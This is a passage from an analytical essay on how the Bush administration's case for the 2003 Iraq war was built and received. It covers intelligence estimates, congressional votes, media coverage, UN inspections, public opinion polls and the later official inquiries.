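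| Ways of delivering germs | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drone aircraft | Probably meant for germ attacks, with a dissent from the Air Force's intelligence chief | No mention of the dissent |

Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had cut phrases such as "we assess" because the White Paper would represent the whole government, not only the agencies. They called the change purely stylistic. That could explain dropping the word "we", but not removing the admission about the stockpile or adding the threat to the homeland. Neither Tenet nor Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, knew who had added the words about the homeland. After a year of work, the staff were still trying to find out how the two versions had come to differ.

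Nobody has shown that the White House ordered the changes. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that they "broke all in one direction", which is hard to explain by haste. The writers did keep one disagreement, noting that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but they did not say that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

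According to Kaufmann, the public version left out forty caveats and dissents. In one, State Department analysts refused to project a timeline for nuclear activities that they did "not now see happening". The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

### Who read the full estimate

Members of Congress could read more than the White Paper. About ten days before the Senate voted, the full estimate became available to all 100 senators in two secure rooms at the Capitol. Congressional aides who guarded the classified copies told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure* traces the same figure of six to a 2005 television interview with Rockefeller, so it may not be an independent count. When the newspaper The Hill asked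 in 2007, 22 of the senators who had been serving in 2002 said they had read the whole estimate. The war was unpopular by then, so senators had good reason to recall reading it. On either figure, most senators voted without reading the whole document.

Reading the classified estimate would have helped senators, though perhaps less than critics later assumed. They would have learned which agencies disagreed and why, but could not have quoted the classified dissents in open debate. Even a careful reader would not have learned how much depended on Curveball. According to Kerr, the Senate committee found that the classified text, too, did not adequately explain the uncertainties to policymakers.

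Members also asked few questions in public. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq from July to October 2002, and Kaufmann found that none of them challenged the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme.

At least ten members of Congress explained their support for war by citing Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq for Clinton and argued in *The Threatening Storm* (2002) that Saddam was too reckless to deter. In 1999 Pollack had written that there was no better alternative to containment. His new argument relied mainly on seven decisions Saddam made between 1974 and 1993, and Kaufmann disputes his reading of them. For instance, Pollack regarded Iraq's 1976 confrontation with Syria as a blunder from which other Arab governments had to rescue Saddam. Kaufmann answers that the quarrel was mainly over a dam on the Euphrates,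 and that Syria gave way and restored the flow of water.

### The votes of October 2002

The House authorised the use of force on 10 October by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate followed shortly after midnight by 77 to 23. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Backs War on Iraq* reports that House Democrats voted 81 in favour and 126 against, and Senate Democrats 29 in favour and 21 against. Only six House Republicans opposed Bush. He signed the resolution on 16 October, according to the Congressional Research Service.

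Congress voted on authorising force against Iraq less than four weeks before the 2002 midterm elections, when every House seat and about a third of the Senate were contested. The Security Council had not yet acted, and no inspectors had returned to Iraq. Bush's father had waited until after the 1990 midterms to seek support for war over Kuwait, and the Security Council had already authorised force by the time Congress voted in January 1991. The House vote that year was 250 to 183, and the Senate vote was 52 to 47.

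The wording was broad. According to the summary in Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 617*, Congress authorised Bush to defend the country against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce all relevant Security Council resolutions. Bush himself would judge whether further diplomacy alone would fail and whether an attack was consistent with the fight against terrorism, and he had to tell congressional leaders, no later than 48 hours after using force, that both conditions were met.

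Many supporters believed they were voting to put pressure on Iraq, not to go to war. Representative Tom Lantos, a Democrat, thought diplomacy would succeed only if Iraq knew it faced the threat of force. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had been undecided, concluded that a yes vote was the best way to get strong action from the UN. They had a point, since on 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and Saddam let the inspectors back in.

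Congress had given up a second vote. Representative John Spratt, a Democrat, proposed authorising force only if the Security Council approved it. Without that approval, Bush would have had to return to Congress. The House rejected this by 270 votes to 155. The Senate defeated a similar proposal from Senator Carl Levin by 75 to 24, with most Democrats voting against it. Opponents of these proposals argued that Iraq had already defied more than a dozen UN resolutions and would defy another. That was a reasonable argument about Iraq's record, but it was not a reason to decide in October when Congress could have waited until March and decided with better information.

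Senator Joseph Biden, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had prepared a text that would have allowed force only to disarm Iraq, not to overthrow Saddam. He dropped it after Bush assured him that disarmament was the aim. Biden promised to object on the Senate floor "every day" if Bush went to war for any other reason, but this promise had none of the legal effect on Bush that the text would have had.

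### Newspapers and television

On 8 September 2002 the New York Times led with a report by Judith Miller and Michael Gordon that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, which officials believed were for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television that morning to support the claim, which officials had given to the newspaper. A viewer could easily have thought the claim had two sources.

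The New York Times's editors reviewed their coverage in a note, *The Times and Iraq*, on 26 May 2004. They found that some reports had left doubtful claims "insufficiently qualified". Several reports depended partly on Iraqi exiles who wanted regime change, and officials eager to invade had often confirmed what the exiles said. The editors also blamed themselves for being too keen on scoops. Five days after the tubes story, their reporters had learned that specialists disagreed about the tubes, but the paper mentioned this only deep in an article on page A13. When the International Atomic Energy Agency challenged the claim about the tubes in January 2003, the paper reported it on page A10. The paper had therefore printed the main objection well before the war, but only an attentive reader would have noticed it.

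Reporters at the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, which owned about 30 local newspapers, were more sceptical. Warren Strobel, Jonathan Landay and John Walcott talked to intelligence and military officials below the top ranks. One official told them that analysts felt strong pressure from the Pentagon "to cook the intelligence books". They interviewed a dozen others, who all agreed with him. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette ran this article on 9 October 2002, the day before the House voted. Knight Ridder had no paper in Washington or New York, so politicians and television producers were less likely to read its stories. Its sources were also anonymous, and senior officials were denying their claims on the record.

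Television reached far more people. Kaufmann cites a count by FAIR, a left-leaning media watchdog, of the people quoted on Iraq on the ABC, CBS, NBC and PBS evening news from 30 January to 12 February 2003. More than half of the 393 were American officials. About 17 percent were sceptical of Bush's policy, but most of these were Iraqi or other foreign officials. Sceptical Americans made up 4 percent of the total, or about 16 people, and half of them were passers-by interviewed in the street. The count covered only two weeks and included Colin Powell's speech to the UN, which must have raised the share of officials.

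*Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), by the political scientists Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, examined a much larger sample, all 1,434 evening news stories on Iraq that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between 1 August 2002 and 19 March 2003. Bush administration officials were the most frequently quoted sources, and the overall coverage leaned towards war. Quotations from opposition Democrats and antiwar groups were rare, but the networks often reported objections from Iraqis and from foreign governments, such as France's, that wanted a diplomatic solution. Viewers therefore heard arguments against the war mostly from foreigners, including the Iraqi government, which Bush was accusing of lying.

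Reporters usually look for disagreement among powerful people, but the Democratic leaders of both houses had agreed to support Bush. Kaufmann thinks this left journalists without prominent figures to build a controversy around. He also suggests that some reporters feared losing access to officials, though he offers little evidence of how much this affected prewar stories. The news carried little criticism of the war, and more might have made it safer for Democratic leaders to oppose it.

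### Powell's speech and the inspectors' reports

The inspectors resumed work on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, and Mohamed ElBaradei headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which again handled nuclear inspections. Under Resolution 1441, the inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including Saddam's palaces.

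Iraq readily gave the inspectors access, but its December 2002 declaration of about 12,000 pages answered few of the old questions about missing weapons. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq still did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

Powell, the senior official whom doubters trusted most, addressed the Council on 5 February and assured it that solid sources supported every statement he made. He played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations, showed satellite photographs of ammunition depots, and presented drawings of the mobile laboratories that Curveball had described. He also repeated al-Libi's story about training in poisons. He admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes, then gave his reasons for thinking they were for centrifuges. His department's analysts had flagged dozens of weak claims in drafts of the speech, according to memoranda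 that the Senate committee published in 2004. His staff removed or changed many of these claims but kept the one about mobile laboratories.

The inspectors could check some of this on the ground. On 14 February Blix told the Council that the movement of munitions in one set of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March he reported that his teams had looked for mobile germ plants and found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had found no underground factories for chemical or biological weapons. They had found a missile that violated the UN range limit, and Iraq had started destroying these missiles under supervision. Blix called Iraq's recent cooperation "proactive" and estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, as Kaufmann notes.

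ElBaradei was firmer that day. His inspectors had made 218 visits to 141 sites and found no sign that Iraq had imported the tubes for centrifuges or tried to buy uranium since 1990. He also announced that the Niger documents were not authentic. After three months, he said, there was "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

ElBaradei could be more definite than Blix because making bomb fuel requires large plants, specialised equipment and nuclear material that inspectors can detect. A small stock of germs or nerve gas is easier to hide. Gaps in Iraq's old accounts also left Blix's staff with a long list of unanswered questions, including what had happened to anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had once made. Supporters of the war could accurately cite this list, and opponents the absence of finds.

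The inspectors' failure to find weapons should have counted for more as the searches continued. Intelligence agencies had suggested dozens of sites to them, and Blix said later that his teams found no weapons of mass destruction at any of these. If the agencies had been right about a large stockpile, some of their best leads ought to have produced something. Iraqi concealment could easily have explained a few failures, but a long run of them also suggested that the information was bad.

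On 16 March Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that his agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. Kaufmann argues that the agency's record on Iraq had been better than its alarmist critics' since the 1980s. He is right about the 1990s and 2003 but overstates the agency's record in the 1980s, when its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering the country's secret weapons programme. Cheney could point to that failure, but it was more than a decade old, and the inspectors had far greater powers in 2003. In December 2002, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that they would trust the administration over the inspectors, while 36 percent said they would trust the inspectors over the administration.

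By early March there were more than 200,000 American troops in the region. Bush could have kept them there while inspections continued, but he had been told to fight before the summer heat. Waiting also meant accepting that the inspectors might finish without finding anything, which would have left Saddam in power and made sanctions harder to defend.

### The second resolution

Blair needed UN backing more than Bush did, because many in his own party opposed the war. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. To pass it, they needed nine of the fifteen votes on the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. Apart from the three sponsors, only Bulgaria openly supported the resolution. France, Russia and Germany wanted the inspectors to have more time, and on 10 March the French president,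 Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote no whatever the circumstances.

The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March without a vote. The Security Council had not voted against the war, but its members had refused to authorise it despite heavy American pressure on the smaller countries. The governments on the Council had heard the inspectors' reports directly, and most had less reason than members of Congress to worry about seeming soft on Saddam. Some also had reasons for refusing that were unrelated to the evidence. Russia and France had commercial interests in Iraq, and Chirac opposed American dominance.

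Bush spoke that evening and gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. He said the governments threatening a veto shared his assessment of the danger, "but not our resolve to meet it". Bruns observes that Bush was recasting his own failure to win over allies as their failure of courage. His statement was partly true, since France also suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons, but he left out that the governments disagreed about whether inspections could deal with the danger. Bush and Blair argued that earlier resolutions already gave them authority to use force. The inspectors left Iraq the next day.

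### Why open debate failed

Kaufmann starts from a common theory that democracies avoid foolish wars because voters suffer the consequences and can hear the arguments tested in public. He argues that Bush won the debate by changing the question. In the 1990s Americans had debated whether Saddam could be kept from attacking his neighbours, and most experts thought he could be. In 2002 Bush asked whether the country could risk Saddam attacking Americans directly or through terrorists.

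In a hypothetical legislature of 100, 40 members want to remove Saddam by force and 60 prefer containment, but 25 of the 60 also think that no risk of an Iraqi terrorist attack is acceptable. If the debate turns to terrorism, those 25 will join the 40 to form a majority for war, without changing their minds about containing Iraq in the Gulf. Kaufmann compares this with the 1850s, when the dispute over slavery split the Democrats and brought the new Republican Party to power, although its economic policies may never have had majority support. He concedes that there is no evidence that Bush's officials planned their campaign in these terms.

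Kaufmann adds four other causes. The White House controlled secret intelligence, and a president has more authority on foreign policy than his critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition were weak, and the shock of September 11 made people less sceptical. Kaufmann believes all but the last are normal features of American politics, so he thinks similar failures could happen again, though he admits that one case cannot show how often.

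The administration's control of intelligence explains a good deal about October, when the agencies' dissents were classified and the White Paper omitted most of them. It explains much less about March, when anyone could read Blix's and ElBaradei's reports. By then, the president's greater authority and Congress's earlier vote mattered more. Kaufmann also claims that the intelligence agencies' mistakes did not cause the errors in the administration's case. But the Senate committee found that the agencies' classified estimate had overstated the evidence, and Bush's officials then exaggerated it further.

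Jon Western notes in *The War over Iraq* (2005) that Americans were already worried about terrorism, Iraq and weapons of mass destruction before the September 11 attacks, and that afterwards most supported removing Saddam, at least hypothetically. The administration thought this support would fade without an aggressive campaign. Western attributes the campaign's success to the executive's advantages in information and propaganda, unity among senior officials, a divided opposition, and the nature and history of Saddam's regime.

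Unity within the government could be added to Kaufmann's list. Powell had been the most prominent sceptic inside it, and his speech in February left opponents without a senior official to quote. Saddam's history also made it easier for Bush to present him as impossible to deter. A cruel ruler can still be deterred if he cares about staying in power, but, as Bruns points out, officials treated Saddam's cruelty as proof that he could not be, so critics had to begin by conceding that he was cruel.

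Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz (2007), in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11*, ask why leading Democrats put up so little resistance to invading Iraq. They argue that Bush's account of the attacks, as the start of a global war between freedom and terrorism, became the only acceptable way to talk about them. Americans had also spent more than ten years hearing that Saddam was evil. Politicians who accepted both ideas in public found it hard to explain why Saddam should be left alone, and those who rejected them risked sounding unpatriotic. They call this "rhetorical coercion", meaning that politicians may still have doubts but no argument they can safely use.

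This fits the leadership better than the party as a whole. Richard Gephardt and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate, both supported the resolution. So did Senators John Kerry, John Edwards and Joseph Lieberman, who all ran for president in 2004. Ordinary fear of losing elections also explains much of this support. Many Democrats had voted against the 1991 war, which ended quickly and proved popular, and those hoping to be president did not want to repeat that mistake. Edwards and Lieberman were not up for re-election in 2002, so the November election cannot fully explain their votes, though the next presidential election might.

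Some Democrats did find an argument against invasion within Bush's account of the attacks, which is a harder problem for Krebs and Lobasz. Nancy Pelosi, the second-ranking Democrat in the House, said that terrorism was the "clear and present danger" and that the work against it was not done. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, voted no and called the resolution "too timid" because it did not give Bush more power to attack international terrorists. Both accepted the war on terrorism and argued that Iraq was a distraction from it. About three-fifths of House Democrats voted with Pelosi, so Gephardt and Daschle could have made the same argument.

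## What the American public believed, and why

When Democratic leaders backed the war resolution in October 2002, voters seemed to have made up their minds about Saddam Hussein. Several polls taken around the first anniversary of the 11 September attacks found that most Americans thought he was responsible for them. This suspicion began before Bush's officials campaigned for war, although many commentators concluded that the officials had misled the public. Pollsters asked about the suspicion in such different ways that it is hard to say how many people held it.

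### The polls on Iraq's part in the attacks

In *When Osama Became Saddam* (2004), Scott Althaus, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, and Devon Largio, a law student, reviewed every publicly available survey question on whether Saddam might be responsible for 9/11. The university summarised the results in a press release titled *Polls, not Bush Administration, helped shape Americans’ bias against Saddam*. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and Lewis, 2003) analysed seven polls taken between January and September 2003. It came from the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), a research centre linked to the University of Maryland.

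| Date | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Would Saddam organise terrorist attacks on American targets in retaliation for recent air strikes? | 73 percent thought it very or somewhat likely | University of Illinois |
| Days after the attacks | Who was responsible? (no names offered) | People mainly named bin Laden | University of Illinois |
| Days after the attacks | Might Saddam have been involved? | As many as eight in ten thought he could have been | University of Illinois |
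| January 2003 | Did Iraq play an important role in the attacks? | 68 percent thought so, including 13 percent who believed there was conclusive evidence | Kull and colleagues |
| 2003 | What was Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda? (several options, from no connection to direct involvement in the attacks) | About one in five chose direct involvement | University of Illinois |

People asked whether Saddam Hussein might have been involved in the September 11 attacks could say yes as a guess, and in September 2001 it was not a foolish guess. After that month, pollsters mostly stopped asking people to name suspects themselves and had them choose from set answers, probably because these were quicker to process. Althaus and Largio argue that this change exaggerated how many people believed he was involved. When PIPA let people say that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda without taking part in the attacks,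 the share who said Iraq took part fell to a fifth.

Althaus and Largio show convincingly that the suspicion of Saddam came first. After ten years of hostility and air strikes, many people expected him to hit back. Bush shared this suspicion. According to Woodward, he said on 17 September 2001, "I believe Iraq was involved" (quoted in Gershkoff and Kushner, *Shaping Public Opinion*, 2005).

Their other conclusion, that the public corrected itself, is more doubtful. They found that the share of people blaming Saddam had fallen ever since the first days after 9/11. But in a September 2003 Washington Post poll, cited in *Shaping Saddam* (Yale Review of International Studies, 2018), 69 percent still thought it likely that he was involved. The questions may not match exactly, but a fall from about eight in ten to seven in ten over two years is slow for a belief with no good evidence behind it.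 Without the speeches it might have fallen faster. Althaus and Largio allow that news coverage and Bush's rhetoric may have helped Saddam replace bin Laden as the main enemy in the public's mind.

### What the speeches could have added

Amy Gershkoff and Shana Kushner, then graduate students at Princeton, tried to measure that rhetoric by counting words in Bush's speeches on terrorism and Iraq from 11 September 2001 to 1 May 2003. One index covered "Iraq" and "Saddam Hussein", and the other covered "terror", "Afghanistan", "Taliban", "bin Laden" and "al Qaeda". From September 2002 the two indexes rose and fell together. In the 13 speeches he gave between his address to the United Nations on 12 September 2002 and May 2003, Bush mentioned terrorism and Iraq in the same paragraph in 12 and in the same sentence in 10. He mentioned Iraq and the 11 September attacks in the same paragraph in seven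 and in the same sentence in four. He did not name bin Laden in the speeches after February 2002.

Gershkoff and Kushner conclude that Bush sold the war mainly as part of the war on terrorism, and that weapons were secondary. They found that his speeches from January 2002 onwards averaged 12.2 references to terrorism and only 2.3 to "weapons of mass destruction" or "weapons of mass murder". This comparison undercounts references to weapons, because Bush often named specific ones instead, such as anthrax, nerve gas or a nuclear bomb. Their finding that he paired Iraq with terrorism does not depend on this comparison and is more solid.

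It is harder to tell whether the speeches changed opinion. Gershkoff and Kushner plot support for the war against the two indices from September 2002. But one of their notes lists an ABC News and Washington Post poll of 29 August, two weeks before the UN speech, in which more than 55 percent already supported war. Support stayed above that level in every poll in that series up to the invasion. So the autumn speeches cannot have created the majority, though they may have helped maintain it. The August poll doesn't show what the public thought before Bush began making his case either, since he had been calling Iraq part of an "axis of evil" since January.

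Their best evidence concerns Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council. The Los Angeles Times polled 1,385 people between 30 January and 2 February 2003, just after Bush's State of the Union address, and interviewed 809 of them again on 7 and 8 February. In the first interviews, 38 percent said they had seen enough evidence that Saddam and al-Qaeda were connected. After Powell's speech, 68 percent said so, and nearly all of the increase came from Democrats. Because the same people answered both times within about a week, it is hard to attribute the 30-point change to anything but the speech and its coverage.

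The question was about a connection with al-Qaeda, though, and people could accept Powell's account of Zarqawi and the poisons training without thinking Iraq had planned the attacks. Support for the war changed much less. About 10 percent of respondents said the speech had turned them from opponents into supporters, and 9 percent had said the same of the State of the Union address. People don't report their own changes of mind very reliably, so some of these respondents may already have been leaning towards war.

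### False beliefs and sources of news

Kull and his colleagues studied mistakes that people could have corrected by following the news. Of the people they polled between June and September 2003, 48 percent believed that American forces had found clear evidence in Iraq that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, 22 percent believed that American forces had found WMD there, and 25 percent believed that most people in the world had favoured the war. All three beliefs were false. Of the 1,362 people who answered all three questions, 60 percent got at least one wrong.

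Support for the decision to go to war rose steeply with the number of mistaken beliefs people held, from 23 percent among those with none to 53 percent with one, 78 percent with two and 86 percent with all three. These beliefs also varied with where people got most of their news.

| Main source of news | At least one of the three mistakes | Thought Iraq was directly involved in the 11 September attacks |
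|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 80 percent | 24 percent |
| CBS | 71 percent | 33 percent |
| ABC | 61 percent | 23 percent |
| CNN | 55 percent | 21 percent |
| NBC | 55 percent | 22 percent |
| Newspapers and magazines | 47 percent | 14 percent |
| Public radio and television (NPR and PBS) | 23 percent | 10 percent |

The study became famous for the middle column, which is usually cited as a criticism of Fox. But Fox viewers were about as likely as viewers of ABC, NBC and CNN to believe that Iraq took part in the attacks. The public broadcasting figures come from very few people, since only 91 in the whole sample named NPR or PBS as their main source.

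Viewers choose their channel, and someone who already trusted Bush might well have chosen Fox. Kull and his colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that included party, voting intention, education, income, age, sex and attention to news. Intending to vote for Bush was the strongest predictor of mistakes, but the odds that a Fox viewer had made at least one of the three mistakes were still about twice as high as for other respondents. The share of Fox viewers who believed that evidence of an al-Qaeda link existed rose from 42 percent among those who did not follow the news from Iraq at all to 80 percent among those who followed it very closely. Among newspaper readers, it fell from 49 percent to 32 percent. This fits the idea that coverage taught people different things, but the most attentive Fox viewers may also have been the keenest supporters of the war to begin with.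 The model did not include what people believed before they chose a channel.

The Austin Chronicle quotes Kull as saying "we cannot assert that these misperceptions created the support", although he thought support for the war would probably have been substantially lower without them.

Two polls from before the invasion give a rough idea of how much the belief that Iraq had a role in the 11 September attacks could have affected support for war. In January 2003 PIPA asked whether people would agree with a decision to go to war if the Security Council refused to approve it. The share who said yes was 56 percent among those who thought they had seen conclusive evidence of Iraq's role, 42 percent among those who believed in that role without having seen such evidence, and 9 percent among those who did not believe in it. If everyone who believed in Iraq's role had answered like those who did not,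 support for war without UN approval would have been about 24 points lower.

In February, PIPA gave respondents a finer scale for describing Iraq's link to the attacks. Support for going to war without the UN was 58 percent among people who thought Iraq was directly involved and 25 percent among those who saw no connection with al-Qaeda. If about a fifth of the public believed in direct involvement, and they had all answered like the people who saw no connection, support would have been only about 7 points lower. Even that estimate is too high, because it attributes the whole difference between the groups to the belief, and people who wanted the war had a reason to believe Iraq was guilty. The firm belief that Iraq took part in the attacks was too rare to account for most of the support, though a vaguer sense that Saddam was involved could account for a good deal more.

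In June 2003, 71 percent of PIPA's respondents said the Bush administration had implied that Iraq was involved in the September 11 attacks. Kull and his colleagues treat Bush's letter to Congress of 18 March 2003 as one such hint, since it mentioned action against those who had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks. Bush was partly repeating the words of the October 2002 resolution, but ordinary readers were unlikely to know that.

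### Voters who kept the belief

By the autumn of 2004, the 9/11 Commission had reported that it found no evidence of Iraqi involvement in the attacks, but many people still believed Iraq was involved. *There Must Be a Reason* (Prasad, Perrin and colleagues, 2009) examined how such people responded when shown the evidence. The researchers mailed a survey to voters in strongly Republican precincts in the Midwest and the South and got 246 usable replies, a response rate of about 25 percent. Of the respondents, 73 percent said that Saddam was directly responsible for the attacks or had given substantial help to those who were.

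In October 2004 the researchers interviewed 49 of these believers, all Bush voters, most for about an hour. They showed each one a newspaper report of the Commission's finding and a quotation from Bush saying his administration had never claimed that Saddam and al-Qaeda orchestrated the attacks together. One person changed his mind. Seven said they had never held the belief, and at least one of those had confused Iraq with Afghanistan when filling in the form. Nearly a third moved on to other reasons for the war. Five knew the state of the evidence but argued against it, for instance by pointing out that Saddam had paid the families of suicide bombers. Another five said, more or less, that they were entitled to their opinion.

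Another seven reasoned backwards from the war. They assumed that the country would not have invaded Iraq without a good reason, and that the attacks were the most obvious one. "If Bush thinks he did it then he did it," one said of Saddam, shortly after reading Bush's words to the contrary. Prasad and her colleagues call this "inferred justification". The reasoning is sensible in some ways, because a president sees intelligence that voters do not, but a public that thinks this way will treat a war as evidence that there was a good reason for it.

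The challenge was weaker than the researchers suggest. Bush had denied *saying* that Saddam was behind the attacks, not that Saddam was behind them, so a careful listener could have accepted the denial and still believed in a link. The interviews also came a year and a half after the invasion, so the researchers concede that they may explain why the belief lasted but not how it began. Eight in ten people already suspected Saddam in September 2001, before there was a war from which to infer Iraq's guilt. The University at Buffalo's press release, *Study Demonstrates How We Support Our False Beliefs* (2009), omitted the researchers' reservation and attributed to them the claim that the belief "did not result from pro-Bush propaganda".

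### Revenge

One of Prasad's interviewees thought that the country would not have gone to war unless someone had attacked it, and added, "I think a lot of it was getting even." A person who thinks this way may not need much evidence about Iraq. Peter Liberman, a political scientist, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist, have argued from survey data that the desire to avenge 11 September raised support for the invasion. Such surveys, like PIPA's, can show that people who wanted revenge were more likely to favour the war, but they cannot easily show which came first, because people who favoured it for other reasons may later have come to describe it as payback.

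Gershkoff and Kushner considered a related motive, a wish to punish Muslims, and rejected it. In surveys about the war in Afghanistan, people who thought poorly of Islam or were suspicious of Arabs were no more likely than others to support it. This is weak evidence about Iraq because about 80 percent of Americans approved of sending troops to Afghanistan, which left little disagreement that prejudice could explain. People can also want revenge without disliking Muslims in general, particularly against a ruler who has been a national enemy for a decade.

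### The United Nations and the final majority

*The War over Iraq* records that soon after the attacks most Americans liked the idea of removing Saddam. But they attached conditions. In a June 2002 poll by the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, 65 percent said the United States should invade only with UN approval and the support of its allies, 20 percent favored going ahead alone, and 13 percent opposed invading. As late as 24 and 25 February 2003, CBS News found that 64 percent wanted to wait for UN approval and 62 percent wanted to give the inspectors more time. Only 31 percent thought Iraq was so dangerous that the United States had to act now.

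Gershkoff and Kushner report that 55 percent supported the war even without UN authorisation, and call public support largely unconditional. This result and the CBS result can both be right because the questions differed. CBS offered waiting as an alternative, and most people chose it. A question about whether to support a war that the UN has refused to authorise doesn't offer that option, and many who would have preferred to wait were willing to support the war.

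Their claim that people did not care whether Iraq had WMD has a similar weakness. They write that more than three-quarters of Americans backed the war whether or not anyone found weapons, though one of their notes gives an average of 64 percent across four polls. But in March 2003 someone could easily believe that Saddam had weapons and that soldiers might fail to find them. PIPA's *Three in Four Americans Say If Iraq Did Not Have WMD* (October 2004) reports the answers to a question about Iraq not having them. Seventy-four percent said the United States should not have gone to war if Iraq had no WMD and was giving al-Qaeda no substantial support, including 58 percent of Bush's supporters.

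When Bush went to war without the UN, less than four weeks after the CBS poll, more than 70 percent of Americans supported him. Nothing the inspectors reported in those weeks had strengthened the case for war. Gershkoff and Kushner attribute about 9 points of support to the usual tendency to rally behind a president in a crisis. They date the jump to 8 March, when Bush made clear in a radio address that he would use force if Iraq did not comply.

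Some Americans who wanted international support for the war seem to have decided that they had it. In late March PIPA asked Americans what people around the world thought of the war. Only 35 percent knew that most opposed it, while 31 percent thought that most favoured it and another 31 percent thought that opinion was evenly divided. In January Gallup International had polled 38 countries and found no majority in any of them for an attack by America and its allies alone. Among Americans who thought most of the world favoured the war, 81 percent agreed with Bush's decision, compared with 28 percent of those who knew most opposed it. Of the three mistaken beliefs PIPA studied, this one predicted support for the war most strongly. Supporters may simply have assumed that others agreed with them, but even so they seem to have found it uncomfortable to think they were alone.

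For the most part, the public permitted the Iraq war rather than pushing Bush into it. In June 2002, only a fifth of Americans were ready to invade the way he did the following March. The public followed him up to a point, most visibly after Powell's speech. Officials made use of its existing hostility to Saddam and suspicion that he had a hand in the 9/11 attacks, and they went to war despite its preference for allies and more inspections. Support fell slowly once the fighting was over. In May 2003, 68 percent told PIPA that the war had been the right decision, and by November 57 percent did.

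## The official inquiries and the dispute over political pressure

As support for the war slipped, the search for Iraq's weapons was turning up almost nothing. David Kay, who had just resigned as head of the Iraq Survey Group, told a Senate committee in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq's missing WMD, written at the time*. Within two weeks Bush and Blair had each agreed to an inquiry, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had been running its own since June 2003. The public wanted to know whether the analysts had simply made mistakes or whether officials who wanted a war had pushed them towards concluding that Iraq had the weapons, but most of the investigators had authority to look into only half of that question.

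### What each inquiry could ask

In February 2004 the Senate committee divided its work into two phases, the first on the agencies and the second on whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. It published the first report that July, four months before the presidential election. In 2005 the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, backed away from the second phase and said it would now be pointless, according to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*. The committee eventually published that phase in parts between September 2006 and June 2008. The part on officials' public statements came last, after Democrats had taken control of the Senate.

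Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, chaired Bush's inquiry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Bush ordered them to assess whether the agencies had the authority, organisation, training and resources to detect weapons programmes. Media Matters (2006), a liberal press watchdog, quotes the commissioners' statement that they were "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence".

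The White House also controlled access to documents. The CIA prepared short articles for Bush each morning, called the President's Daily Briefs. The White House let the Robb-Silberman commission read the briefs on Iraq, but the commission could not ask what Bush did with the information. The Senate committee meant to examine his speeches, but the White House refused to let it see the briefs.

In Britain, Blair appointed Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to lead an inquiry. Butler's terms of reference did mention the government's use of intelligence, but he chose to concentrate on systems and procedures rather than individuals, and the Conservative leader withdrew his party's support in protest. Only the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which Blair's successor set up in 2009, could examine the whole process from intelligence to decision. It took seven years, and by then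 everyone responsible had left office.

| Inquiry | Could it examine how leaders used the intelligence? | Finding on pressure or distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, first phase, July 2004 | Not yet | No evidence that officials pressured analysts over Iraq's weapons |
| Butler, July 2004 | In part | No deliberate distortion |
| Robb-Silberman, March 2005 | No | No evidence of political pressure on the weapons assessments |
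| Senate committee, second phase, 2006 to 2008 | Yes, by comparing speeches with intelligence | Officials went well beyond the intelligence on al-Qaeda |
| Chilcot, July 2016 | Yes | Blair's office did not improperly influence the published dossier, but the government showed unjustified certainty |

### What they blamed

The Senate committee's main explanation was "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a group adjusting their opinions to fit what they take to be the consensus. The agencies had formal ways to challenge shared assumptions, such as appointing people to argue the opposite case, but nobody used them. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the committee's staff that outside reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody had different views. However, analysts in two departments were disagreeing about the aluminium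 tubes at the time.

The committee also found that some of the October 2002 estimate's admissions of uncertainty made Iraq's programmes look larger. The estimate warned that analysts were probably seeing only part of the programmes because Iraq hid them so well, but it did not add that analysts could not tell a hidden programme from a dormant one.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives a similar account. Analysts started from the reasonable hypothesis that a ruler who had used and hidden such weapons before probably still had some, and over time it "hardened into a presumption". They then wanted proof that Iraq was unarmed, which hardly any evidence could supply. The commissioners thought the President's Daily Briefs made things worse, because short articles with striking headlines left no room for doubt.

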